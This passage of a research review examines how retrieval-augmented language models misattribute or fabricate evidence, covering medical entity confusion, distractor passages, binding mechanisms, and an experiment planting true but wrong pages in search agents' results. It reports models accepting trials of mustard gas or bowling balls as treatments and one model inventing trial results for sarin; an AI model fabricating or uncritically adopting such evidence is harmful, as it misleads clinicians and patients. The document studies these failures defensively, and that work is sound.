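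Mo and colleagues took 203 questions to which the experts had given a firm answer. They then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, replace the treatment everywhere, in the question and in the trials. Each question got four versions:

- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for something else, such as insulin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

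There were 809 altered records instead of the intended 812 because GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the toxic ones. Nine models then answered the questions with and without the trials. In the multiple-choice version, they could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

Without the trials, the models chose "uncertain" more often and were less likely to give the experts' answer for the original treatment. With the trials in the prompt, they answered much as they did for the real treatment. Telling a model that it was an experienced clinician made no difference, and telling it to be sceptical helped a little. Even with that instruction, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points for every model. Mo and colleagues had a model check 1,600 outputs for refusals, and it found none.

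The reasoning that the models wrote before answering rarely showed that they had noticed anything odd. One did object that cocaine would not be part of treatment for HIV and questioned the article. Another supposed that a "SIM card" might be some kind of flat, absorbable material. But once the trials were in the prompt, up to 80% of outputs about poisons showed no awareness of the problem. (Claude Sonnet 4.5, another language model, made these judgments. It agreed with human labels on 90% of a sample of 70.)

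Following the documents isn't always a mistake in these tests. New drugs often have strange names, so accepting a trial of "blirbex" is arguably correct. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know how models should respond in every case. Accepting the trials of bowling balls and mustard gas is stronger evidence of a problem, because a model has plenty of knowledge that makes those trials doubtful.

None of this is entity confusion, because the question and the altered trials are both about mustard gas, and the model correctly attributes the results to it. The answer would pass an entity-attribution check even though the documents are false. In the doctor's case, the model attributes information from true documents to the wrong entity. A tester could turn the same material into a test of entity confusion by changing only the trials. A question about exemestane, a breast cancer drug, would then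 come with trials of blirbex, and a careful model would abstain.

The two failures may still share a cause. For one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Mo and colleagues measured the probability of each possible answer before the model wrote anything. Without the trials, the probability was spread over several answers. Adding the trials moved most of it to a single answer and left almost none on "uncertain", whatever the treatment. If four well-written reports on drug Y have a similar effect, a model could already favor a figure for X before it has reasoned about which drug the figure describes. Mo and colleagues didn't test mismatched documents, so this is a guess.

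In an example that resembles the ablation, they also asked GPT-5-mini, without supplying any trials, whether health status improved more with sarin, a nerve agent, than with ordinary support for managing one's own illness. The model invented results, replying that both groups had improved and that the differences between them were small.

### Does medical training make the error worse?

Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialising a model with extra training on medical text "amplifies the failure" to tell drugs apart, and they cite failure rates of up to 86.7% among medical and biomedical models.

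A medical model having the worst result is weak evidence about medical models as a group. If 4 of the 13 models were medical and specialisation made no difference, a medical model would still come out worst about 31% of the time. Medical models may also be smaller or older than the general models. The fairest comparison is between a medical model and the general model its developers adapted, because the two are the same size and about the same age. The abstract doesn't indicate whether the 13 models include such pairs.

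Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models, with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions drawn from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The best model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% correctly. When they compared medically trained models with their general counterparts, medical training did not raise accuracy in any pair and lowered it in most. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 7B and its general counterpart, Qwen2.5 7B, were almost equally accurate.

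Most MedEvidence questions come with trials that answer them, so low accuracy doesn't by itself show entity confusion. The closest test is a set of questions whose correct answer is "insufficient data". For these, annotators supplied studies that tested the right treatment against a different control, or that left out the outcome in the question. If the question compares a drug with a placebo and the only study compares it with another drug, a model that answers from this study makes an error much like entity confusion, because it treats one control as the other. The models did only slightly worse on these questions than on those whose answer was "higher" or "lower". But the comparison of medical and general models pools every type of question, so it doesn't show whether medical training made this mistake more common.

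Some of the lost accuracy may come from failure to follow the answer format rather than from weak medical ability. Polzak and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it didn't exactly match one of the five permitted labels, so a model could lose points even if its reasoning was sound. Further training can make a model worse at following such instructions. Of the three medical models Mo and colleagues tried, they could use only HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, because it was the only one that had a large enough context window and followed their instructions consistently.

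Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) found a different pattern in *MedMeta* with another pair of models, Gemma 27B and its medical version, MedGemma 27B. The models wrote conclusions for 81 meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of several earlier ones. A panel of three language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one.

| What the model received | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 27B |
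|---|---|---|
| The title, with instructions to reason in steps | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Abstracts of all the right studies | 2.72 | 2.58 |
| Search results, five per query | 2.68 | 2.37 |
| Search results, ten per query | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| The right abstracts with their claims reversed | 1.00 | 0.98 |

MedGemma had a clear advantage when the models relied on memory. With the right abstracts, the gap shrank to 0.14 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Ratings of 20 of the meta-analyses by people with medical backgrounds also showed no significant difference. When Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in the abstracts, every model in the study scored about 1. MedGemma's extra medical knowledge evidently didn't help it detect that the evidence was wrong.

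That matches what Mo and colleagues found for HuatuoGPT, which was no more sensitive to the altered treatments than Qwen2.5-7B. In the individual cases they describe, HuatuoGPT was less sensitive. It accepted the substituted treatments, including a liver transplant, while Qwen flagged the substitutions as potential problems. The two models differ in more than medical knowledge, though, because HuatuoGPT's developers also trained it to reason at length before answering. Mo and colleagues suspect that this reasoning training made it rely more on the documents.

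| Comparison | What the test measures | Effect of medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Caruzzo and colleagues, 13 models | Entity confusion | Worse, but pairing unclear |
| Polzak and colleagues, several pairs | Agreement with expert reviews | None or worse |
| Ha and colleagues, one pair | Quality of a written conclusion | No significant difference with the right abstracts |
| Mo and colleagues, one pair | Doubt about implausible evidence | No improvement |

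Medical training doesn't seem to protect a model that is reading documents. The claim that it makes entity confusion worse rests mainly on Caruzzo and colleagues. The other three studies measure something else, so their results make the claim plausible but don't confirm it. MedGemma shows that a medical model isn't necessarily worse at using retrieved studies in general.

Size could account for some of the difference if the medical models in the benchmark were small. On MedEvidence, accuracy rose substantially between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and then levelled off. But larger models don't seem to be better at rejecting bad evidence. In the MedCounterFact tests, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was about as insensitive to the altered treatments as the 8-billion-parameter version. A small medical model might therefore misread more trials than a large general one without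 being more likely to accept bad evidence.

The effect of model age is harder to assess. The newest models that Mo and colleagues and Ha and colleagues tested date from 2025, so their results may not hold for the strongest general models of 2026. If the benchmark by Caruzzo and colleagues compared recent general models with medical models built on older ones, progress between generations could be mistaken for an effect of specialisation.

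The best alternative explanation may be that medical models are less likely to abstain when they should. General models already abstain too rarely. In *GaRAGe*, a benchmark in which annotators marked the relevant passages, models declined to answer at most 31% of the questions that had no relevant passage. Medical training could make this worse. HuatuoGPT-o1, for example, was trained on medical problems whose answers a program could verify. Such problems always have an answer, so training on them may teach a model to always give one.

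Running a matched pair of general and medical models through cells F and J of the drug design can separate abstention from attribution. Both models should abstain in both cells, but only J has trials of Y. Suppose the general model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time in each cell. If the medical model did so 80% of the time in each, medical training would have made it worse at abstaining, and the trials of Y would only supply the content of its wrong answers. If the medical model's rate were 40% in F and 80% in J, it would be specifically prone to using evidence about other drugs.

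### Keeping track of which result belongs to which drug

To avoid entity confusion, a model must link the 62% to Y. Researchers who study models' inner workings call this binding. As a model reads, it represents each word as a list of numbers, called an activation, which comes to reflect the surrounding text.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. They found that the activations behave roughly like sums:

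Alice: e(Alice) + b₁   France: a(France) + c₁

Bob: e(Bob) + b₂   Thailand: a(Thailand) + c₂

Here e(Alice) represents Alice, and a(France) represents France. The vectors b₁ and c₁ act as matching tags, which Feng and Steinhardt call binding IDs. To answer where Alice lives, the model selects the country whose tag matches hers.

They tested this by editing the activations. When they subtracted b₁ from Alice's activation and added b₂, and did the opposite for Bob, the models tended to place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, even though the text was unchanged. They also found that models have more trouble telling two pairs apart when their tags are more similar.

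In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models on longer lists of entity pairs. In short lists, the models mostly looked up an entity by its position in the text. As the lists grew, this became unreliable for pairs in the middle, and the models compensated partly by using the words themselves. If a text says that Ann loves pie, a model can use the word "pie" to retrieve "Ann".

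Entity confusion may be a failure of this system, but that is a hypothesis, because neither of these binding studies tested drug trials in a RAG system. Reports on X and Y cover the same disease and share most of their vocabulary, so they are hard to tell apart by their wording. A trial report may also name the drug once and then call it "the study drug" for several pages.

There is also reason to doubt that misbinding explains the doctor's case. Her documents cover only two drugs and give response rates only for Y. A model that can keep Alice and Bob apart should be able to do the same here, although trial reports are much longer than Feng and Steinhardt's sentences. Misbinding seems to better explain errors made when the right answer is in the prompt, such as GPT-4o's mix-up of Mozart and Bobby McFerrin.

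A case study by Mo and colleagues suggests another way documents could affect a model's representation of a drug. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish 50 everyday objects from 50 medical treatments, and it was right about 95% of the time. They then used it to classify the word "toaster" in altered trials where a toaster was the treatment. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified it as a treatment. This didn't happen when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials, so a medical context alone was not enough to cause the change.

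This experiment tested one word in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. It shows that documents can quickly override what a model has learned about a familiar object. The meaning of a new drug's name should be even easier to change, because the model has learned little about it. But the altered trials explicitly described the toaster as the treatment, whereas trials of Y may never mention X, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can transfer results from one name to another.

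A model could also distinguish the two drugs and still give the wrong answer. It might report the closest available figure because it was asked for one, or treat Y's figure as a reasonable estimate for X, perhaps because the drugs belong to the same class, without saying so. These explanations predict different results.

| Possible cause | After adding a trial of X | If asked which drug the patients in the cited trial took |
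|---|---|---|
| The model binds Y's result to X | Some errors continue | It often answers X |
| The model feels out the nearest figure to fill a gap | Errors mostly stop | It answers Y |
| The model infers X's effect from Y's without saying so | Errors mostly stop | It answers Y, and errors are more common within a drug class |

The ablation results fit the gap-filling explanation best, since the models kept making clinical claims when there was no result left to misbind. They don't rule out misbinding in the original condition, because a model might misbind a result when one is available and invent one when none is.

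The follow-up question in the table would be easy to ask, but the model can reread the documents before replying. A correct reply therefore wouldn't show that the model had identified the right drug when it wrote the original answer. Editing the activations, as Feng and Steinhardt did, would be a more direct test. A researcher could strengthen the tags that tie the 62% to Y and see whether the model stops reporting that figure for X. This requires access to the model's internals, so it is limited to models whose developers have released the weights.

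## Which mixes of retrieved documents do the most harm?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from research on distraction, a broader problem than entity confusion. A distracting passage lacks the answer but is related enough to the question to lead the model to a wrong one. If the question is about X, a trial of Y can distract the model, but so can a passage about X that mentions the wrong year. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) develops a score for how strongly a single passage distracts a model.

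### Scoring a single passage

Amiraz and colleagues put one question q and one irrelevant passage p into a prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage rather than from its own knowledge, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of the passage is

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(the model abstains, given q and p)

The score takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write an answer. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the score uses the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE".

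Suppose a model abstains with probability 0.3 when it is given the doctor's question and one trial of Y. The trial then has a distracting effect of 0.7. If the model abstains with probability 0.9 when it is given the question and the paper on how X acts in the body, that paper has a distracting effect of only 0.1.

The 0.7 doesn't show what the model would have answered. The model might report Y's 62% with probability 0.5 and invent a figure with probability 0.2, or the other way round, and the score would be the same. A careful reply that reports the 62% as Y's result also raises the score, because it doesn't begin with "NO-RESPONSE". A habit of ignoring instructions raises it too, and Falcon-3-3B, one of the models in the study, often answered regardless of what the passage contained.

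Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, where a model's tendency to answer anyway should raise every score about equally. A tester who wants the rate of entity confusion still has to read the answers. The score also covers only one passage at a time, so it can't measure the combined effect of several trials of Y.

The study tested seven open models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 4,700 questions from four public question sets. The passages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. To make sure a passage was irrelevant, the researchers discarded it if it contained the reference answer or if a checking model flagged it as implying the answer.

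Passages' distraction scores correlated strongly across models, and Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage itself. Individual passages can still affect models very differently. One example in the paper scored 0.04 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 1.00 with two of the 3-billion-parameter models.

### Better search can return worse distractors

The average distracting effect of irrelevant passages was highest near the top of the search results and declined down the list. Adding a reranker increased the average effect in the top five positions. This is probably because a passage has to look like an answer to rank highly, and that resemblance can also mislead the model.

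Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that RAG systems make more mistakes with irrelevant passages from strong retrievers than with those from weak ones. Amiraz and colleagues consider their results consistent with this, but they used only one ordinary embedding model, so their support for the claim comes mainly from adding the reranker.

A stronger search also finds the right passage more often, so these results don't mean that a weaker one would be better overall. In the doctor's case, however, the collection has no trial of X in D, so a stronger search may just return the trials of Y that most resemble the missing one. A reranker that gave heavy weight to drug names could rank those trials lower, but the study didn't separate passages about the wrong entity from other distractors, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

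### A distracting passage beside the right one

To test whether a passage's distracting effect score predicts wrong answers, Amiraz and colleagues added irrelevant passages to prompts that already contained the correct passage. They called an irrelevant passage hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. The questions came from Natural Questions. Each loss in the table is the average of two runs, one with the correct passage first and one with it last.

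| Model | Accuracy with the correct passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

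Adding a single hard distractor passage lowered the models' scores by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, and the largest model lost the least. The drop was 4.9 to 8.2 points larger than with a weak distractor, which controls for the presence of a second passage.

These losses of accuracy can have any cause, but in one case the cause is easy to see. The question was when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the correct answer was April 2005. A passage from the reranked search results gave September 29, 2007, when the channel began showing a later English dub by another company. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for all seven models. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even with the correct passage in the prompt. The passage is true, but the model used a fact about the later version of the series to answer a question about the earlier one, which is very close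 to entity confusion.

### Steering the search away from the answer

Ordinary search doesn't always turn up a strong distractor, so Amiraz and colleagues also tried "answer-skewed" retrieval, which looks for passages close to the question but far from its answer. With E_Q(q) for the question's embedding and E_D(a) for the embedding of the correct answer, one version searches with the vector

E_Q(q) − λE_D(a)

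where λ sets how strongly to avoid the answer. The projection version subtracts only the part of the question's vector that points in the answer's direction:

E_Q(q) − λ (⟨E_Q(q), E_D(a)⟩ / ‖E_D(a)‖²) E_D(a)

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of axis-by-axis products and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. Suppose that both embeddings have length 1 and that the cosine between them is 0.8, an invented figure. The new search vector then has these cosines:

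| λ | Version | Cosine with the question | Cosine with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Subtraction | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | Projection | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Subtraction | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 1 | Projection | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Subtraction | −0.45 | −0.89 |
| 2 | Projection | −0.28 | −0.80 |

At λ = 0.5, the search vector stays close to the question, and in the experiments the method returned almost the same passages as ordinary search. At λ = 2, the vector points away from both the question and the answer, and many of the retrieved passages were off topic. Their average distracting effect was only 0.08 for subtraction and 0.19 for projection. Amiraz and colleagues chose subtraction with λ = 1.

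Even then, the passages were less distracting on average than those from ordinary search. The method is still useful because it sometimes finds a stronger distractor that ordinary search misses. For about 48% of the questions, the most distracting passage came from a method other than ordinary search with reranking.

Answer-skewed retrieval needs a correct answer to subtract, so it can't be applied directly to the doctor's question, where the right response is to abstain. A tester could subtract the drug's name instead. In the five-axis example, where the third axis represents the name X, subtracting that name twice changes the question from (3, 2, 1, 0, 0) to (3, 2, −1, 0, 0). The new vector has a cosine of 0.93 with the trial of Y in D and 0.86 with a trial of X in D, so the search would rank the neighbour above the right trial even if the collection held both. Amiraz and colleagues did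 not try this, and it might work less well with real embeddings, which don't keep names on a separate axis.

### Writing distractors of four kinds

A collection may contain no good distractor for a question, especially one on a niche topic. Amiraz and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passages.

| Kind | What the passage does | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Gives true information about something similar | Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, it gives his eldest son's birth date |
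| Hypothetical | Describes an imagined or past situation with a different answer | Asked about fifth-anniversary gifts, it describes hunting trips in ancient Rome |
| Negation | States a wrong answer and denies it | It calls a wrong belief about students' taxes a common misconception |
| Modal | States a wrong answer as uncertain | It says workers may have built the pyramids with a spiral embankment |

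The related-topic passage about Lincoln states that Robert Todd Lincoln was born on August 1, 1843. A model that gives this date for Abraham Lincoln has attributed one man's birth date to another. Under the instructions, this kind of passage had to be about an entity similar to the one in the question, and it was the only kind that had to be factually correct. A trial of Y also fits this description.

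However, related-topic passages were the least distracting of the four kinds, and modal passages were the most. In another example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The related-topic passage named two other Willie Nelson songs and the films that used them. It scored 0.03 or less with six models and 0.34 with Falcon-3-3B, which answered correctly when the right passage was also present. A modal passage suggested "Smokey and the Bandit II" while noting that this was wrong, and Falcon-3-3B gave that title as its answer.

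These results don't show that evidence about neighbours is fairly harmless. Models have seen Lincoln's birth date many times in training, but they haven't seen a new drug's response rate that way. The related-topic instructions also didn't require passages to contain the kind of fact the question asked for. For a question about which city has the Petronas Towers, one sample passage mentions a travel agency with offices in Rome, which few readers would take for the towers' location. The *One Piece* passage, by contrast, gave the kind of date the question asked for. The harm seems to depend on how well the neighbour's fact fits the question, but the four kinds of passage don't vary this separately.

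*Sieve and Sage* (2026) compares some similar passages on questions whose retrieved documents contain the answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, replacing one document with a conflicting passage cut accuracy from 35.09% to 22.81%, and an adversarial passage cut it to 24.56%. Negated passages often did less harm. The MedQA percentages match 20, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 57, so the sample may be small. The conflicting passages in this test also contradict the right answer, whereas trials of Y don't contradict anything about X.

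### Training on the distractors

Amiraz and colleagues then used their strongest distractors to train two of the Llama models. The training set had 800 questions with five passages each. Half the examples had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and in the other half all five were distracting. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary search results, with and without reranking.

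After training on the hard examples, Llama-3.2-3B reached 74.5% on TriviaQA and 49.7% on WebQuestions, compared with 67.6% and 42.1% after training on ordinary results. Llama-3.1-8B gained less. On PopQA, one of the four question sets, it did slightly worse than after training on reranked results, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Most of the gain came on questions whose passages lacked the answer. On those TriviaQA questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 36.9% to 54.1%, and the correct answers can only have come from its memory. The training examples gave the correct answer as the target even when all five passages were distracting, so the models learned to ignore bad passages and answer anyway. That behavior is useful for trivia but unsuitable for the doctor's question, because the model has no memory of X. Training against entity confusion would need examples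 whose target is to abstain.

### From single passages to mixes

A mix of documents can do harm in ways that a single passage can't. Its important properties include whether it lacks evidence on X, how many of its documents concern Y, how similar those documents are to what the question asks for, how specific their results are, and how all the documents are ordered.

Missing evidence on X is probably the most harmful of these. A hard distractor is defined as a passage that draws an answer more than 80% of the time when it is the only passage. When the right passage is also present, a hard distractor lowers accuracy by only 5.9 to 11.5 points. The two figures measure different things, and the researchers picked the passages for their high scores, but the gap suggests that good evidence on the queried entity gives a lot of protection. These results are about distraction in general. Cells J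 and E of the drug design would test whether the same is true of entity confusion.

The effect of the number of documents has some theory behind it. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, model attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its prompt. In their model, one item holds the answer and N distracting items compete with it, each with a randomly drawn score. The answer's score has a ceiling, but the highest of the N competing scores tends to rise as N grows. If p is the chance that a given distractor alone takes too much attention, and a₀ is the accuracy of a model that fails to use the right item, their limit on accuracy becomes

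A ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀)(1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 5% and a₀ = 0, accuracy can be at most 90% with two distractors, 81% with four and 36% with twenty. To keep accuracy high, the answer's advantage over a typical distractor must grow roughly with the square root of log N.

The formula assumes that the distractors' scores are independent. Four reports on Y share most of their vocabulary, so if one attracts too much attention the others probably do too, and the four would count as fewer than four independent distractors. The formula also assumes that the right evidence is in the prompt. The doctor's prompt contains no trial of X, so a single trial of Y has no correct evidence to compete with, and further trials may add little harm. They might even help, if four reports that all name Y made it more obvious that none concerns X.

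To test the prediction, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact in prose from an old novel, added decoy sentences with the same phrasing but different values, and asked GPT-4o for the fact. Accuracy fell as the passage grew. *MUDDLE* tested newer models on a more realistic task, with 270 questions about reports, papers and other long documents. It added two or four whole documents to the one with the answer. The extra documents were either on a similar topic or of about the same length and chosen at random from the distractors for other questions.

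| Model | Right document only | Two similar | Two random | Four similar | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Going from two similar documents to four lowered accuracy for gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 but not for gemini-3.5-flash. The differences are only a few points, and some of the lost accuracy may come from models that abstained, because the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues' test with sibling entities, such as the Olympics of different years, came closer to entity confusion. There too, the harm depended on the model, and adding siblings didn't always increase it. Yigit-Sert varies misleading text that contains false information rather than true information about a neighbouring entity.

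In 2024, a group that included two members of the *Distracting Effect* team found that random documents don't lower the quality of answers and sometimes improve it, while related but irrelevant ones do harm. The table roughly supports this for gpt-5-mini. Its accuracy with random documents stayed within 1.5 points of the baseline, and similar documents did significantly worse when *MUDDLE* pooled the results for two and four documents (p = 0.016). For the other two models, random documents sometimes did more harm than similar ones, and four random documents lowered grok-4.3's accuracy by 3.7 points. Random passages also accounted for about half of the loss that Park and Lee measured. Random text does less harm than similar text in most tests, but testers can't assume that it is harmless.

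Similarity affects entity confusion more than these small differences suggest. In the siblings test, a small model's accuracy on the Chinese questions fell by almost 11 points. Ghaffari and colleagues also varied the decoys while keeping prompt length fixed, and decoys in the same format as the target fact caused the largest drop. Trials of X and Y share a format because medical journals report results in much the same way whatever the drug.

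The specificity of the neighbour's evidence is the only property whose effect on entity confusion has been tested directly. When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the entity-specific clinical evidence in an ablation, the error disappeared. The ablation compared having such evidence with having none, so it doesn't show whether a precise response rate misleads more than a vague statement that Y works well.

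Amiraz and colleagues found that highly ranked passages distract more, but they tested one passage per prompt, so the finding is about search rank, not position in the prompt. When they combined two passages, they averaged over both orders. *MUDDLE* kept the right document's position the same for every model. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that putting relevant passages first doesn't reliably prevent errors when distracting ones follow. None of these tests shows whether a model is more likely to confuse X with Y when the trials of Y come first or last.

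The results suggest that the worst mix resembles the doctor's, with no trial of X and one or more trials of Y that report the kind of figure the question asks for, in the same disease and format. This is partly guesswork, because the tests varied these properties one or two at a time and mostly counted all wrong answers together.

### Do biomedical claims show the same pattern?

Most of these studies use questions about films, rivers and company reports, but Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested retrieval on health claims. They collected claims from five existing datasets and asked models whether the evidence supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. For each of the 1,752 claims in the test set, the system searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, reranked the results and gave the highest-ranked abstracts to the model.

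The study compared three inputs: the claim alone, the claim with retrieved abstracts, and the claim with the dataset's reference evidence. The scores below are macro-F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms for each verdict and weights the three verdicts equally. A perfect score is 1.

| Type of model | Claim alone | With retrieved abstracts | With reference evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
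| Biomedical classifiers | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |
| Language models giving only a verdict | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |

The language models and the classifiers, which are smaller models that choose a verdict without writing text, both did much better with the right evidence, so they could use it. The retrieved abstracts barely helped the language models and made the classifiers do much worse. When the language models also had to write out their evidence, retrieval gave mixed results, and it lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score with three of four prompts.

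Deka and Singh also measured how much of the benefit of reference evidence the retrieved abstracts recovered. For example, if a classifier gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5 from the claim alone and 0.9 with the reference evidence, the gain is 0.4. Retrieved abstracts that raise the probability to 0.7 recover half of that gain and score 0.5, while abstracts that lower it to 0.3 score −0.5. The measure, called Bio-GRACE, limits each score to between −1 and 1, then averages the scores over the claims where reference evidence helps. The average was negative for all three classifiers, from −0.11 to −0.20. Retrieval changed correct verdicts to wrong ones about twice as often as it corrected wrong ones.

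The averages hide large differences between the datasets.

| Dataset | Claims in the test set | Original source among the top 10 results | Bio-GRACE | Language models' score, claim alone → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 105 | 89.5% | 0.68 | 0.118 → 0.502 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0% | 0.44 | 0.291 → 0.486 |
| HealthVer | 510 | 6.4% | −0.03 | 0.453 → 0.408 |
| HealthFC | 73 | 0% | −0.22 | 0.335 → 0.471 |
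| PUBHEALTH | 974 | 4.8% | −0.38 | 0.257 → 0.224 |

The pattern from general questions holds at the extremes. PubMedQA's claims come from PubMed abstracts. The search usually found the right abstract, and retrieval helped a great deal. PUBHEALTH contains news stories and public health misinformation. The decisive evidence for these is often not a journal article, so the search returned abstracts on related topics, and performance fell.

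SciFact and HealthFC complicate this, because retrieval improved the language models' scores on both even though the search never found the original source for either. Other articles can evidently settle a claim as well as the original does, or at least push a model towards the right verdict. HealthFC's negative Bio-GRACE score comes from the classifiers, so the same abstracts apparently distracted one type of model and helped another, though with only 73 claims, that could be partly chance.

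In a simulation, Deka and Singh used retrieval only for the datasets where its Bio-GRACE score was positive. This raised the classifiers' average from 0.547 to 0.567 and the language models' from 0.331 to 0.381. They chose the datasets without a separate validation set, so a real system would probably gain less.

The study supports the view that plausible biomedical text can do harm when it doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't show how much of that harm comes from entity confusion. An abstract can fail to settle a claim because it tests another drug, covers other patients or measures another outcome, and the study doesn't separate its errors by these causes. To find out, someone would have to take the claims where retrieval turned a right verdict into a wrong one and check which treatment each retrieved abstract was about.

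## Can true documents be planted to mislead a search agent?

In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues added true statements to the search results of language-model agents, and most of the agents became less accurate. Unlike a plain RAG system, a search agent writes its own queries, opens pages from the results and repeats this until it settles on an answer. It therefore has more chances both to check a doubtful fact and to come across a planted one.

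The test covered three fairly small or low-cost models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30.5 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times with planted documents and three times without. The agents searched the live web through Google on xbench, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The fourth benchmark, BrowseComp+, has its own fixed document collection.

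To get documents that were true but wrong for the question, Zhang and colleagues had a language model change one condition of the question so that its answer changed too. For example, one question was how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024, and the answer was 123. Changing the year to 2023 made the answer 108. A separate check confirmed that the new question was unambiguous, that the sources supported its answer and that the old answer was no longer correct. The planted documents gave the 2023 figure and named the year, so a careful reader would see that they don't answer the question about 2024.

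Each question had ten planted records, each consisting of a search result and an artificial web page. Whenever an agent searched, the software pooled these records with the real results, ranked them all by embedding similarity to the query and returned the top ten. The question, the tools and the way the agent produced its answer were the same in both conditions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each agent lost.

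| Model | xbench | GAIA | BrowseComp+ | HLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 17.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.3 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 | 5.3 | −9.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The overall average is 5.9 points, but two of the models account for almost all of it. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for six of the eleven losses and for Gemini's 9.3-point gain on BrowseComp+.

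Zhang and colleagues also counted how often an agent's final answer was the planted one, such as 108 for the staff question. Agents gave planted answers in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, including the one where accuracy rose. These results are compatible because adopting a planted answer doesn't lower accuracy if the agent would have got the question wrong anyway.

Planted pages can also help the agent. One question asks for the protagonist of a video game and identifies the game only through clues about the company that adapted it for a console. Without planted pages, Gemini settled on the wrong company and answered "Bounty Bob". The planted page answered a related question, giving the name of the game as *Venture*. Gemini then looked up the game's protagonist and correctly answered "Winky". Hints like this may explain the gain on BrowseComp+.

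In other cases, an agent rejected the planted answer but was still misled by it. Tongyi was asked for a chemical's ID number in the PubChem database and found a planted page that gave the chemical's molecular weight, 325.8. It recognised the figure as a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's ID. Planted records may also reduce accuracy just by taking the place of real results in the top ten.

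### Why late, answer-shaped evidence does more harm

The effect was stronger when the planted evidence appeared later and when it was more "answer-shaped", meaning it looked more like a finished answer. Timing probably matters because an agent that finds the 2023 figure near the end of its work has few steps left to find the 2024 one, and because the planted figure is then among the last things it reads before answering.

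The planted snippets stated their answer outright, and the pages behind them repeated it in an answer field, a summary and a conclusion. Finding the real answer often takes more work, such as counting the albums in a discography. An agent looking for a number may stop when it finds one that needs no further work.

The records of individual runs fit this explanation. Agents sometimes rejected a planted answer when it was of the wrong type. GPT-5 mini dropped a five-digit county code because the answer had to be a ZIP code. Tongyi, asked which episode of *True Detective* contains a certain line, found a page naming the episode's director, classed it as answering "a different subquestion", and kept searching. But Tongyi accepted the 2023 staff figure, which was the right type of answer. The doctor's case has no type mismatch either, because she wants a response rate and the trials of Y report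 one.

### How many of the errors are entity confusion?

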